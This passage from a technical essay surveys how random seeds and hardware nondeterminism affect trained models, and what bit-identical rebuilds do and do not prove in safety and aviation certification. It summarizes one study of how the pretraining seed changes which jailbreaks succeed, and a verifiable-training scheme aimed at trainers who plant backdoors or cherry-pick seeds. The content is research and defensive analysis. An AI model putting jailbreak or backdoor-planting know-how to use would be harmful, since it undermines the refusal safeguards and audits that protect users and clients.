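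Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that networks trained with different seeds can differ greatly even on familiar inputs. They trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image's pixels can change the network's answer. At one limit on the size of the change, the verifier succeeded for an average of 54.3% of the test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across seeds, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

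The networks differed most at this limit, but the standard deviation was still above 20 points at slightly smaller and larger limits. Le and Cao also split their test images in half, as Jordan had. For the digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966, so the differences between networks were not just an effect of which images were tested. For a set of Mars photographs the correlation could be as low as 0.31, and Le and Cao warn that a seed that is robust on those photographs may not stay ahead on new images.

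The verifier stopped after five minutes per image, and a failed proof does not show that a harmful change exists. Some of the spread may therefore reflect how hard each network is to analyze. Even so, a developer would be able to prove much more about one network than about another with the same accuracy.

### Image generators and their main score

Average performance on familiar data can vary more between seeds than Jordan's classifiers suggest. *The FID Lottery* studies the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for image generators, which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better. The researchers trained 25 generators with different seeds and scored ten sets of images from each. The generators' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, and their standard deviation was 3.2 times the typical value for sets from the same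 generator.

The generators were trained on ImageNet and their images were compared with ImageNet photographs, so the experiment measures how well they do what they were trained to do and includes no stress test. The standard deviation between seeds was about 1.3% of the score, and two scores that differ by less than that can reasonably be treated as a tie. This standard deviation stayed between 1% and 2% for all four model sizes, so larger models did not remove the variation.

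One experiment in the study comes closer to testing underspecification. A generator's guidance setting controls how strongly it steers toward the requested category. Tuning this setting separately for each seed roughly halved the relative spread, but it also changed which seeds were best. Eight of the 25 generators moved by at least five places in the ranking. The ranking therefore depended on a setting that developers choose after training.

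### Seeds in language-model pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that language modeling is "largely stable" across seeds. The paper covers 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed gave different initial weights and batches of text. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was consistent across seeds, except for two runs at the largest size whose loss had suddenly spiked during training. The models also learned grammar and other linguistic information at similar points in training, and stored it in similar ways.

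They also compared individual answers, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The siblings ended training at about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models use them equally often, c is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to the same answer on 62.5% of questions. Two models could therefore have the same accuracy and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. These are small models that get many questions wrong, and they have more room to disagree than accurate ones.

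Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable benchmarks, which may be too small or contain poor questions. This explanation is plausible for their tests but fits D'Amour and colleagues' BERT results less well. In those results, models from the same pretraining run resembled each other, and measurement noise alone would not produce such clusters.

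Larger models also vary with the seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when every run used the same data order and only the initial weights differed. Results were relatively stable on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the measure closest to the training objective, but models with similar perplexity did not always have similar benchmark scores.

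### Which properties stay put

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found stable and unstable properties in the same model. They fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and trained one configuration with three seeds. The seed set the data order and the starting values of the adapter weights. The models then answered 1,000 Greek questions on mathematics, common sense and logic:

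| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of a data or recipe change that the researchers had measured from single runs. The experiment invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Reasoning length, by contrast, stayed between 132 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos consider this better evidence of stability than the Greek share, which cannot exceed 100%.

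Logic scores depended heavily on the model's default answer. Each statement in the logic questions could be true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed lowered the share of true statements that the model labeled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. The researchers interpreted this as a shift in the default answer, not a loss of ability.

Three runs are too few to estimate the usual size of the effect precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The three models also don't meet the protocol's condition of equal scores, since the model trained with seed 43 scored lower on the main benchmark. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a single run can mislead, but weaker evidence that equally good models behave differently. The speech study is stronger evidence for the second claim because its six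 models tied on held-out recordings.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines how ordinary fine-tuning can make language models stop showing their reasoning, another behavior that hardly depends on the seed. When Qwen3-8B trained on examples with an empty reasoning section, valid reasoning on chemistry questions fell to about 10% after 400 steps and to zero by step 700, with both seeds. Olmo-3-7B, a model from another developer, also followed nearly the same course from one seed to the other. Across 24 combinations of model, training method and test set, the final rates of valid reasoning differed by at most 6.6 points between seeds.

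In these studies, a behavior that the training examples demonstrate repeatedly, such as reasoning in Greek or leaving the reasoning section empty, tends to survive a change of seed, because a model without it would have a higher loss. Average accuracy on familiar data is usually stable for the same reason. The properties that vary between seeds are mostly ones that the examples leave open, so models can differ in them and still have a low loss. These include accuracy on a new type of recording, the accuracy gap between groups of speakers, and the default answer to a question the model can't solve.

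The pattern helps to guess which properties need testing, but it can't replace the tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether it helps a language model to train on artificial strings before ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, the main benefit was about the same size across three seeds. The models' ability to retrieve text word for word improved with two of the seeds but got slightly worse with the third, so a developer who had run only the third would have concluded that the artificial strings hurt retrieval.

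## What fixing the seed holds constant

Fixing the seed does not guarantee that a rerun will produce the same model. If the developer does not also fix the arithmetic, the rerun can give a model almost as different from the original as a new seed would. Even full bitwise control stops helping once someone changes the data or the software.

### Varying one source of randomness at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, gave each source of randomness in training its own seed to vary one while holding the others fixed. GPU nondeterminism has no seed, so they could only switch it on or off. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 100 times for each row of the table below. Its accuracy was about 90%.

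| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of training images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU nondeterminism | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Everything except the initial weights | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| Everything | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The standard deviations have margins of error of 0.01 to 0.02 points, so the rows are hard to tell apart. If the four sources had independent effects that added up, their variances would add, and varying everything would give

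√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.47 points.

The observed spread was 0.26 points. Removing one source of variation therefore reduces it very little. Fixing every seed but keeping the ordinary GPU routines still leaves a spread of 0.22 points, about 85% of the full amount, and two such runs disagree on nearly as many images as two runs with different seeds. Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern in a small language model.

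Jordan's finding that sibling networks make nearly independent errors suggests a reason, since another source of randomness can't make independent errors more independent.

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When they fixed the seeds and let only the execution vary, two networks disagreed on 14.68% of test images. When they made the execution deterministic and varied the seeds, the figure was 14.89%. Average accuracy was 76.60% in one case and 76.61% in the other. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that developers should either control nondeterminism at every level or not control it at all. They also call deterministic tools critical for AI safety, but their figures limit that claim, because deterministic tools with varying seeds leave nearly all of the disagreement, and fixing the seeds as well only picks one of the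 disagreeing networks.

Nondeterminism doesn't always matter this much. In *The FID Lottery*, rerunning training with the same seed hardly changed the image generators' scores. But individual outputs can change even when the overall score barely does. In the ResNet-50 experiment, accuracy varied about half as much between same-seed runs as between runs with new seeds (0.05 points against 0.10), but nearly the same share of predictions changed.

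The changes also affect some categories and groups more than others. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photographs, accuracy on a single category varied up to 23 times as much as overall accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues also trained a classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its performance varied most for men and older people, who had the fewest examples of the trait it had to detect. Men with the trait made up 0.8% of the photographs, compared with 14.1% for women with the trait.

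A fairness score compares groups, so it may change between runs even when the seed does not. Qian, Pham and colleagues studied this problem in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair? An Empirical Study of Fixed-Seed Training* (2021). *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) cites that study in its work on drawing stable conclusions from fluctuating fairness scores. Nondeterminism can also undermine claims that a method makes models fairer. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues describe a re-examination of bias-reduction methods for clinical text models that found no statistically significant improvement after accounting for nondeterminism in training.

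### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would produce this much variation. They trained one network deterministically, then trained a second the same way, except that they changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

After one pass over the training data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three (41.27% against 30.85%), then narrowed to 0.12 points by the end of training (90.0% against 90.12%). The researchers then repeated the experiment 100 times, picking a weight at random each time. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when everything varied.

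This explains why the rows in the table look alike. Any source of randomness that changes the weights, even slightly, causes at least as much variation as a one-bit change. The same held on ImageNet, where a one-bit change gave 20.6% disagreement and full randomness gave 20.7%. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, an easy task, where a one-bit change gave 0.30% and full randomness gave 0.56%.

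The instability disappears in linear models. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a classifier with no hidden layer, no test predictions changed. As with the speed sensors, runs that start close together stay close. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when training is this sensitive. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both to the end with identical data order and deterministic arithmetic. They then averaged the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured how far the loss of the averaged network rose above the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. The largest rise is called the barrier. A high barrier, unlike one near zero, means that training took the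 two networks to different dips in the loss.

Changing one weight at the start of training reliably produced a high barrier. Nudges made after 0.5% of training had much less effect, and halfway through, a nudge had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier. Kwok and colleagues also reordered one network's units to match the other's, in case the two differed only by a harmless rearrangement. This did not lower the barrier, so they conclude that the networks probably compute different functions.

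Summers and Dinneen's results seem to conflict with those of Kwok and colleagues on timing. Summers and Dinneen kept training deterministic for the first 50 of 500 passes, then switched on one source of randomness. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. But their randomness continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues nudged training only once. The two studies also measured different things. Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers on individual examples, so early training may determine which dip a run ends in without determining every prediction.

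### Rerunning a language model with its own seed

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much the pretraining seed determines a language model's refusals. (A jailbreak is a request that gets a model to answer when it should refuse.) They started from three released one-billion-parameter models, pretrained on the same data with different seeds, which set both the initial weights and the data order. They then gave every model the same further training, including examples of refusing harmful requests, with each of four post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

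They then sampled 20 answers to each request in a fixed test set from each of the twelve resulting models, and recorded how often each model refused each request. Agreement between two models is the correlation between their refusal rates across requests, corrected for the noise from having only 20 samples. It is 1 if the two models' refusal rates rise and fall in proportion from request to request.

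Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the three models twice more with its original seed. They checked that the initial weights matched the original run's bit for bit and that the data order was the same, but they used ordinary, nondeterministic GPU routines. They then gave the reruns the same post-training.

| What the two models have in common | Agreement on refusals |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
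| The same pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985. It also did little to keep the weights close. Two runs with the same seed already had different weights after the first training step, and the first rerun's final weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of runs with different seeds were from each other.

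A change of hardware doesn't explain the low agreement. The original model was trained on a different type of GPU from the two reruns, which agreed with it at 0.839 and 0.842. The reruns shared hardware and software and agreed with each other at 0.851, but the difference from the other two figures is too small to distinguish from chance. Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order. Both kinds of pair agreed at 0.822, about the same as pairs that shared neither (0.823).

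The advantage of a shared seed is small and uncertain. On harmless requests, runs with the same seed agreed less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851). The study also had only three released models trained on this data, and its margins of error account for the choice of test requests but not the choice of models.

With bitwise control, every rerun would have produced the original base model, and the post-trained versions would have agreed at about 0.985 instead of 0.844. The 0.814 would not have changed, because it compares models from different seeds. A developer who wants to know whether the data and training method determine which requests a model refuses needs the comparison across seeds.

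### Fine-tuning

A fixed seed seems to preserve more when training starts from a pretrained model. Chang and colleagues repeated one post-training run with the same base model and seeds, but without bitwise control, and the two results agreed at 0.997. When they changed the seed for the last stage of post-training, agreement fell to between 0.981 and 0.989.

Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LODESTAR*, found a clearer gap between changing the seed and repeating a run. They fine-tuned a small language model to write one short text for the prompt of a second model, which answers questions from retrieved documents. The score, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the second model's answers match the correct ones. Three seeds, which changed how the training questions were grouped and ordered, gave 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390, a standard deviation of 0.0054. When the researchers repeated the first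 run on the identical training file, it scored 0.5333, a difference of only 0.0010, even though the random sampling of candidate texts during training differed.

However, this is a single rerun. If reruns varied as much as new seeds do, two runs would still score within 0.0010 of each other about one time in ten. The score also measures only the text the fine-tuned model wrote, so two quite different models could score alike.

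Kwok and colleagues found some support for the pattern. In their experiments, pretrained networks tolerated perturbations orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialized ones did. But stability varied with the task, and for language models, more pretraining sometimes reduced it. On two of five language tasks, fully pretrained BERT had higher barriers after fine-tuning than versions from earlier in pretraining. A developer can't assume that a fine-tuning run is stable without repeating it.

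Fixing the seed also reproduces unlucky results. In the Greek fine-tuning study, one of the three seeds scored more than seven points below the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that this is an occasional failure affecting roughly one run in three, although three runs can't establish the rate. If they had trained only with that seed and repeated the run bit for bit, they would have got the same low score every time, and it would have looked like a property of their data.

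They also calculated how many seeds they would have needed to compare two training recipes properly. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds per recipe is about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, here 4.4 points. Their largest measured effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points would have needed about 40. They could not afford either.

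### Updates to the data, software or hardware

Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, suggest thinking of a training procedure as giving each person a distribution of possible outcomes. In their example, a lender trains a model to predict credit scores. Each trained model gives an applicant one score, but repeated training gives that applicant a range of scores. The ranges of two applicants can overlap, so only some of the models distinguish between them. Fixing the seed and the arithmetic selects one score from each applicant's range without narrowing the ranges.

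A fixed seed selects the same model only if nothing else changes. Suppose the lender corrects a typing error in one customer's income and retrains with the old seed. The network starts from the same weights and sees the customers in the same order, but the first batch that contains the corrected record gives a different gradient, which changes the weights by far more than one bit. If Summers and Dinneen are right that any change to the weights causes at least as much variation as a one-bit change, the new model should differ from the old one on about as many predictions as a sibling model would.

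Although the one-bit experiments did not involve corrected records, Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that a correction might matter less if the record first appeared late in training. But training often makes many passes over the data, so the record would usually appear early and again in every later pass.

In language model training, a small correction to the data can affect much more than one example. Open-1B's documents form one continuous stream, so adding a word to an early document would shift the boundaries of every later window of tokens, and almost every later batch would contain different text.

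A new library version can produce a different model, even with the same seed, if it adds numbers in a different order or rounds them differently. New hardware also produces a different model if the deterministic routines work on only one type of chip. Systems like RepOps solve the hardware problem, but they can't keep the weights the same when the data changes.

After the update, a developer's thorough tests of the old model may provide little more evidence about the new model than about any model trained with a different seed, even though the record still lists the same seed. The effect of the correction is also hard to isolate. In one sense the correction caused every difference between the two models, since nothing else changed. But an unrelated edit of the same size might have caused just as many differences, so measuring the correction's effect requires training models with several seeds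 on the old data and several on the new.

A developer who wants to keep most of a model's behavior can continue training from its existing weights instead of starting again. Chang and colleagues found that models made from one pretraining run agreed far more closely than models from separate runs. But the weights also keep whatever the model learned from the faulty record, unless further training removes it.

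Averaging several networks is another option. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two independently trained averages of five networks disagreed on 4.1% of test images, and two averages of twenty disagreed on 2.0%, compared with 10.7% for two single networks. Updating an average should therefore change fewer predictions, but training takes five or twenty times as much compute. As in the speed sensor example, the average can also be consistently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

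### Seeds chosen for their scores

Fixing a seed also raises the question of how the developer chose it. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, taking about 30 seconds for each. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely consider a gap that large significant. On ImageNet, Picard fine-tuned three pretrained models with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst seeds for each model differed by about half a point.

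There is only weak evidence for Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. If accuracy followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the best of 10,000 runs would be expected to reach about 90.9%, so the winning seed did no better than luck would predict. Picard also scored all the seeds on the same images, and Jordan found in a split-half test that high-scoring runs have almost no advantage on other images. Training is also unstable, so there is no reason to expect a seed that wins with one version of a program to win after a small change to it.

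Researchers can search through seeds without intending to. Someone who tries fifty small adjustments to a model and keeps the best result has in effect also tried fifty seeds, because even an adjustment with no benefit changes the course of training. Picard adds that major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and that reviewers tend to favor those that report high scores. Picard believes that many results are overstated, but does not claim that most published methods are ineffective.

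Bitwise reproducibility does not expose this problem, because a lucky result repeats as exactly as any other. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) argue that perfectly repeatable methods can produce findings that don't hold up, and they describe cases in which a slightly different experiment would not support the finding. They consider it useful to be able to regenerate the same numbers, but more important to check that the finding survives.

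Picard's experiment shows how this could happen. Suppose a team publishes the best seed's 90.83% as evidence that its new classifier beats an older one that scores 90.5%. Anyone who reruns the code with bitwise control will get 90.83% again, which confirms that the team reported its number honestly. Someone who tries a few other seeds will get about 90.0% and find that the new classifier is worse. Picard recommends training with several seeds, and several data splits if possible, and reporting the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum.

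## What a bit-identical rebuild proves in a safety argument

A safety argument is a written case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might include as evidence a bit-identical rebuild, in which someone repeats the recorded training run and gets exactly the same weights. The rebuild is strong evidence about where the weights came from, but it provides little evidence about how the model will behave on untested inputs.

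*Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) surveys the terms researchers use and distinguishes reproducing a result, which makes a copy of it, from corroborating a hypothesis, which requires new evidence. A bit-identical rebuild produces a copy. Copies are still useful in ordinary software, where engineers combine them with other evidence.

### From requirement to binary

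Developers of safety-critical software work along a chain from requirements to source code to a binary. Take a cabin-pressure warning in an aircraft:

1. The requirement is that the system shall warn the crew when the air in the cabin is as thin as the air outside at 10,000 feet.
2. A programmer writes source code for it, such as `if (cabin_altitude > 10000) warn();`.
3. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the aircraft's computer runs.

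Reviewers can check the source code against the requirement by reading, because the same threshold appears in both. They can also test that the warning stays off at 9,999 and comes on at 10,001. The binary is much harder to read, so checking it against the source code requires a different kind of evidence.

Part of that evidence comes from configuration control. For the pressure warning, the developers would record the versions of the requirement, the source files, the compiler and its settings, the libraries and the binary. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires that developers can regenerate the binary from such records, for example during an investigation.

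Compiling the same source code twice often gives different files, because build programs may insert the date or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers make a build reproducible by removing these differences, so that anyone with the same source code and tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. A match shows that the binary came from that source code. This matters if an attacker controls the build. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered a source file while the company's build system was compiling it, so customers received a backdoor even though the stored source code looked clean. Rebuilding the clean source code on another machine would have produced a different binary and exposed the change.

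A reproducible build gives no evidence that the source code meets its requirements. If the programmer types 100000 instead of 10000, every rebuild will contain the same mistake. Rebuilding also can't expose malicious code already in the source. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in the published source package of xz, a widely used compression tool. Anyone who rebuilt the affected Linux packages from that source would have reproduced the backdoor.

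A reproducible build is valuable mainly because people can read the source code. Whatever reviewers learned from the source also applies to the binary, except where the compiler introduces errors.

### The link that a trained network lacks

A bit-identical rebuild shows that a neural network's weights came from the declared data, code and seed, just as a reproducible build shows that a binary came from its source. But a reviewer who reads the data and training code still does not know what the network will do.

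Suppose the pressure warning were a network trained on recordings from past flights. The number 10,000 might not appear in the weights or the training code. The network may have learned a threshold close to it, or it may respond to another signal that accompanied low pressure in the recordings. A rebuild would produce the same network in either case.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why aviation standards like DO-178C are hard to apply to machine learning. These standards assume that engineers have specified the system's behavior and can trace it through to the code. In machine learning, the intended behavior emerges from training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, also stops being informative. An untested line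 of ordinary software may be one that no requirement called for, but every input to a neural network exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

The committee writing a machine-learning standard for aviation describes the same gap in a presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Engineers can trace source code to functional requirements, but they cannot directly trace the low-level design that a machine developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency likewise notes, in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), that a learned system's behavior may be hard to describe fully through "flow-down of requirements".

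Developers of neural networks write requirements, such as a minimum accuracy and a list of operating conditions, but they don't have a description detailed enough for a programmer to implement. The weights take the place of that description. When a pipeline is underspecified, F* contains many different predictors that all meet the requirements the developer wrote and tested.

Aircraft computers usually can't run the software that trained the network, so engineers convert the trained network to another form, sometimes with less precise weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the conversion can introduce subtle differences. Rebuilding the training run does not cover this step, so the configuration record has to include it as well.

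### A C program that can do two things

Ordinary source code does not always determine a program's behavior either. Consider a line in the C programming language that is meant to stop a machine before a counter overflows:

`if (level + 100 < level) stop();`

On most computers, the variable `level` can hold whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647. If it holds 2,147,483,600, adding 100 exceeds the limit, and the processor typically wraps the result around to −2,147,483,596. The result is less than `level`, so the machine stops, as the programmer intended.

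But the C standard classifies this kind of overflow as undefined behavior, which means it places no requirements on what the program does. A compiler may therefore assume that overflow never happens. Under that assumption, adding 100 always gives a larger number, the condition is never true, and the compiler can delete the check. Widely used compilers do this when a developer turns on optimization, and the machine then keeps running.

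Either version of the program can be reproducible. A thousand rebuilds with the same compiler would give identical binaries, without the check if optimization is on and typically with it if optimization is off. The C standard permits both versions, regardless of how many times either one is rebuilt identically.

Source code does not always determine how ordinary software behaves, so ordinary software does not always differ from neural networks in this respect. The source code and language standard can allow several programs, and the compiler settings select one of them, just as the seed selects one of the models that the data and objective allow.

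The comparison is imperfect because undefined behavior permits anything, whereas a model in F* must at least score well on held-out data. C also has a milder category, unspecified behavior, which is closer to underspecification. For example, in the call `f(a(), b())`, C allows either `a` or `b` to run first.

Programmers can also find and close the gap in C much more easily. An engineer can say exactly which values of `level` cause the overflow, and the standard determines the result of the comparison for all the others. Rewriting the check as `if (level > 2147483647 - 100)` avoids the overflow. Some compilers also have a setting that makes overflow wrap around, which amounts to adding a requirement. Nobody has a comparable list of the inputs on which sibling neural networks disagree. Developers have to look for them with stress tests, and closing a gap may take new data or a new objective.

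### What aviation guidance asks for

DO-178C has been in use since 2011, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it for airborne software. It covers configuration management in detail but has no provisions on training, so it requires neither repeatable training nor stability when the seed changes.

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, includes the objective that developers "should provide evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process". To meet it, EASA suggests estimating how much the trained models vary, for instance by retraining on random resamples of the data, and choosing a type of model simple enough that the variation does not become large. This method is closer to the replicable algorithms of Impagliazzo and colleagues, where the training data changes, than to a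 bit-identical rebuild, although the objective's wording alone could be read as a request for one. A developer could rebuild a model bit for bit even if training on a fresh sample would have produced a quite different model.

EASA's only request for exact repetition in this part of the guidance concerns data preparation, where it wants each operation "shown to be reproducible".

Another EASA objective is to analyze the stability of the learning algorithm. EASA mainly has in mind changes to the training data, such as replaced examples or wrong labels, but adds that other sources "may also be considered such as random initialisation of the model". Testing several seeds is therefore optional.

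Even a developer who does both analyses could miss underspecification. In the speed sensor example, every resample of the two training rows contains only rows on which the sensors agree, so training from (0, 0) always ends at (0.5, 0.5) and the estimated variation is zero. Varying the starting weights would not reveal the problem either, because the resulting models disagree only when a sensor fails.

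EASA asks for tests in adverse conditions, including out-of-distribution cases, but only on the single trained model. A developer who also ran those tests on the models from the stability analysis would essentially be following D'Amour and colleagues' protocol, but EASA's objectives do not call for this.

EASA also wants developers to identify the hardware and software used for training and how they chose the initial weights. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and focus on the fixed, configuration-controlled model that will run on the aircraft. If a developer wants to argue that the training process reliably produces a safe model, the training tools have to be qualified, meaning shown to be trustworthy enough for that purpose.

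The guidance is still changing. EASA proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. The comment period ended on August 12.

The industry standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, has also taken longer than planned. In August 2025 its committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The first issue covers only networks that stop learning before deployment, and only functions up to assurance level C on a scale where A is the most critical.

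In describing its task, the working group writes that AI, unlike other avionics software, has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for the networks that the first issue covers. A network with fixed weights is a fixed function, apart from rounding, and Open-1B shows that even training can be deterministic. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs more precisely as "neither random nor unpredictable" but derived from learned correlations instead of human-written requirements. Making the computation deterministic would not supply those requirements.

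Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the draft standard emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA has listed six characteristics for which it expects developers to set requirements, and repeatable training is not among them. The six include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, its behavior outside the intended operating conditions, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs.

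In a similar early case, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, and chose it as a trial because a wrong suggestion would have minor consequences. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

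### Checking a declared recipe by rerunning it

A rebuild is most useful when the person who needs the model did not train it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of an education start-up that pays a company to fine-tune a language model on the start-up's own data. The company could add examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor, or save money by stopping early. In their scheme, a client who becomes suspicious asks a trusted auditor to repeat the training:

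1. The trainer gives the auditor the architecture, the training settings and the random choices.
2. The auditor repeats the whole run, saving the weights at the same points as the trainer did.
3. Both compute a hash of every saved state and combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
4. If the final hashes match, every saved state matches. If they differ, the two parties work back down the tree to the first saved state on which they disagree.
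5. A judge with little computing power can then check the short stretch of training before that state.

Each level of the tree halves the remaining states, so a search over 1,024 saved states takes ten rounds. Verde uses a similar search but continues it down to a single operation.

The trainer and the auditor may have different GPUs, which would normally give different weights. Srivastava and colleagues have both parties compute in higher precision than the model needs and round after each intermediate operation, which removes most of the differences. A difference can survive when a value falls almost halfway between two representable numbers. For example, if both parties round to two decimal places and one GPU returns 0.12501 while the other returns 0.12499, the first rounds to 0.13 and the second to 0.12, and the runs diverge.

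To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too. But copying the direction every time would cause other errors. If the trainer gets 0.12001 and rounds down to 0.12, an auditor who gets 0.11999 and also rounds down will get 0.11. The trainer therefore records a direction only when the value is far enough from the nearest representable number. Otherwise, both round to the nearest one.

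With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for a language model with 117 million. They estimate that an earlier approach, which compares the weights themselves at every step, would need over 140 times as much storage and still leave some statistical error. Cryptographic proofs of correct training would spare an auditor from repeating the run, but they are far slower. One recent system took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 examples.

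The recorded rounding directions become another declared input. Changing one bit of one weight can alter a network's predictions about as much as changing the random seed, so an auditor should also check that the training computation could have produced each recorded direction without tampering.

A match shows that the trainer followed the recipe. If the start-up asked for the audit because its model gave strange answers, the cause must then lie in the recipe, such as the start-up's data or the base model it chose. The match doesn't show which of these is responsible.

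It also matters who chose the seed. A dishonest trainer could train twenty models with different seeds, keep one with a trait the client would object to, and truthfully declare its seed, and every replay would match. The threat is realistic, since Ganesh, Chang and colleagues could steer a fairness gap by changing only the data order. The client can prevent this by choosing the seed, or by agreeing to take it from a public lottery draw held after both parties have fixed the rest of the recipe.

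### Tampering, faults and incidents

A bit-identical rebuild can detect whether someone inside the company altered the data or the weights after the developer declared the recipe but before it published a hash of the finished weights. Later changes can be detected without a rebuild, because anyone can hash a downloaded copy and compare the result with the published hash. A rebuild can't detect tampering with the recipe itself, as Open-1B's audit illustrates with backdoors in disclosed data.

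Repeatable runs also make faults easier to find, although a single fixed seed can hide them. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, interviewed 20 practitioners at Huawei. The practitioners wanted to keep randomness in testing because it exposes more problems, but they then had trouble reproducing the problems they found. Chen and colleagues record the random values that a run uses and replay them, so developers can vary the randomness from run to run and still repeat any run that goes wrong. Together with fixes for GPU nondeterminism, this method reproduced the results of all seven models in the study.

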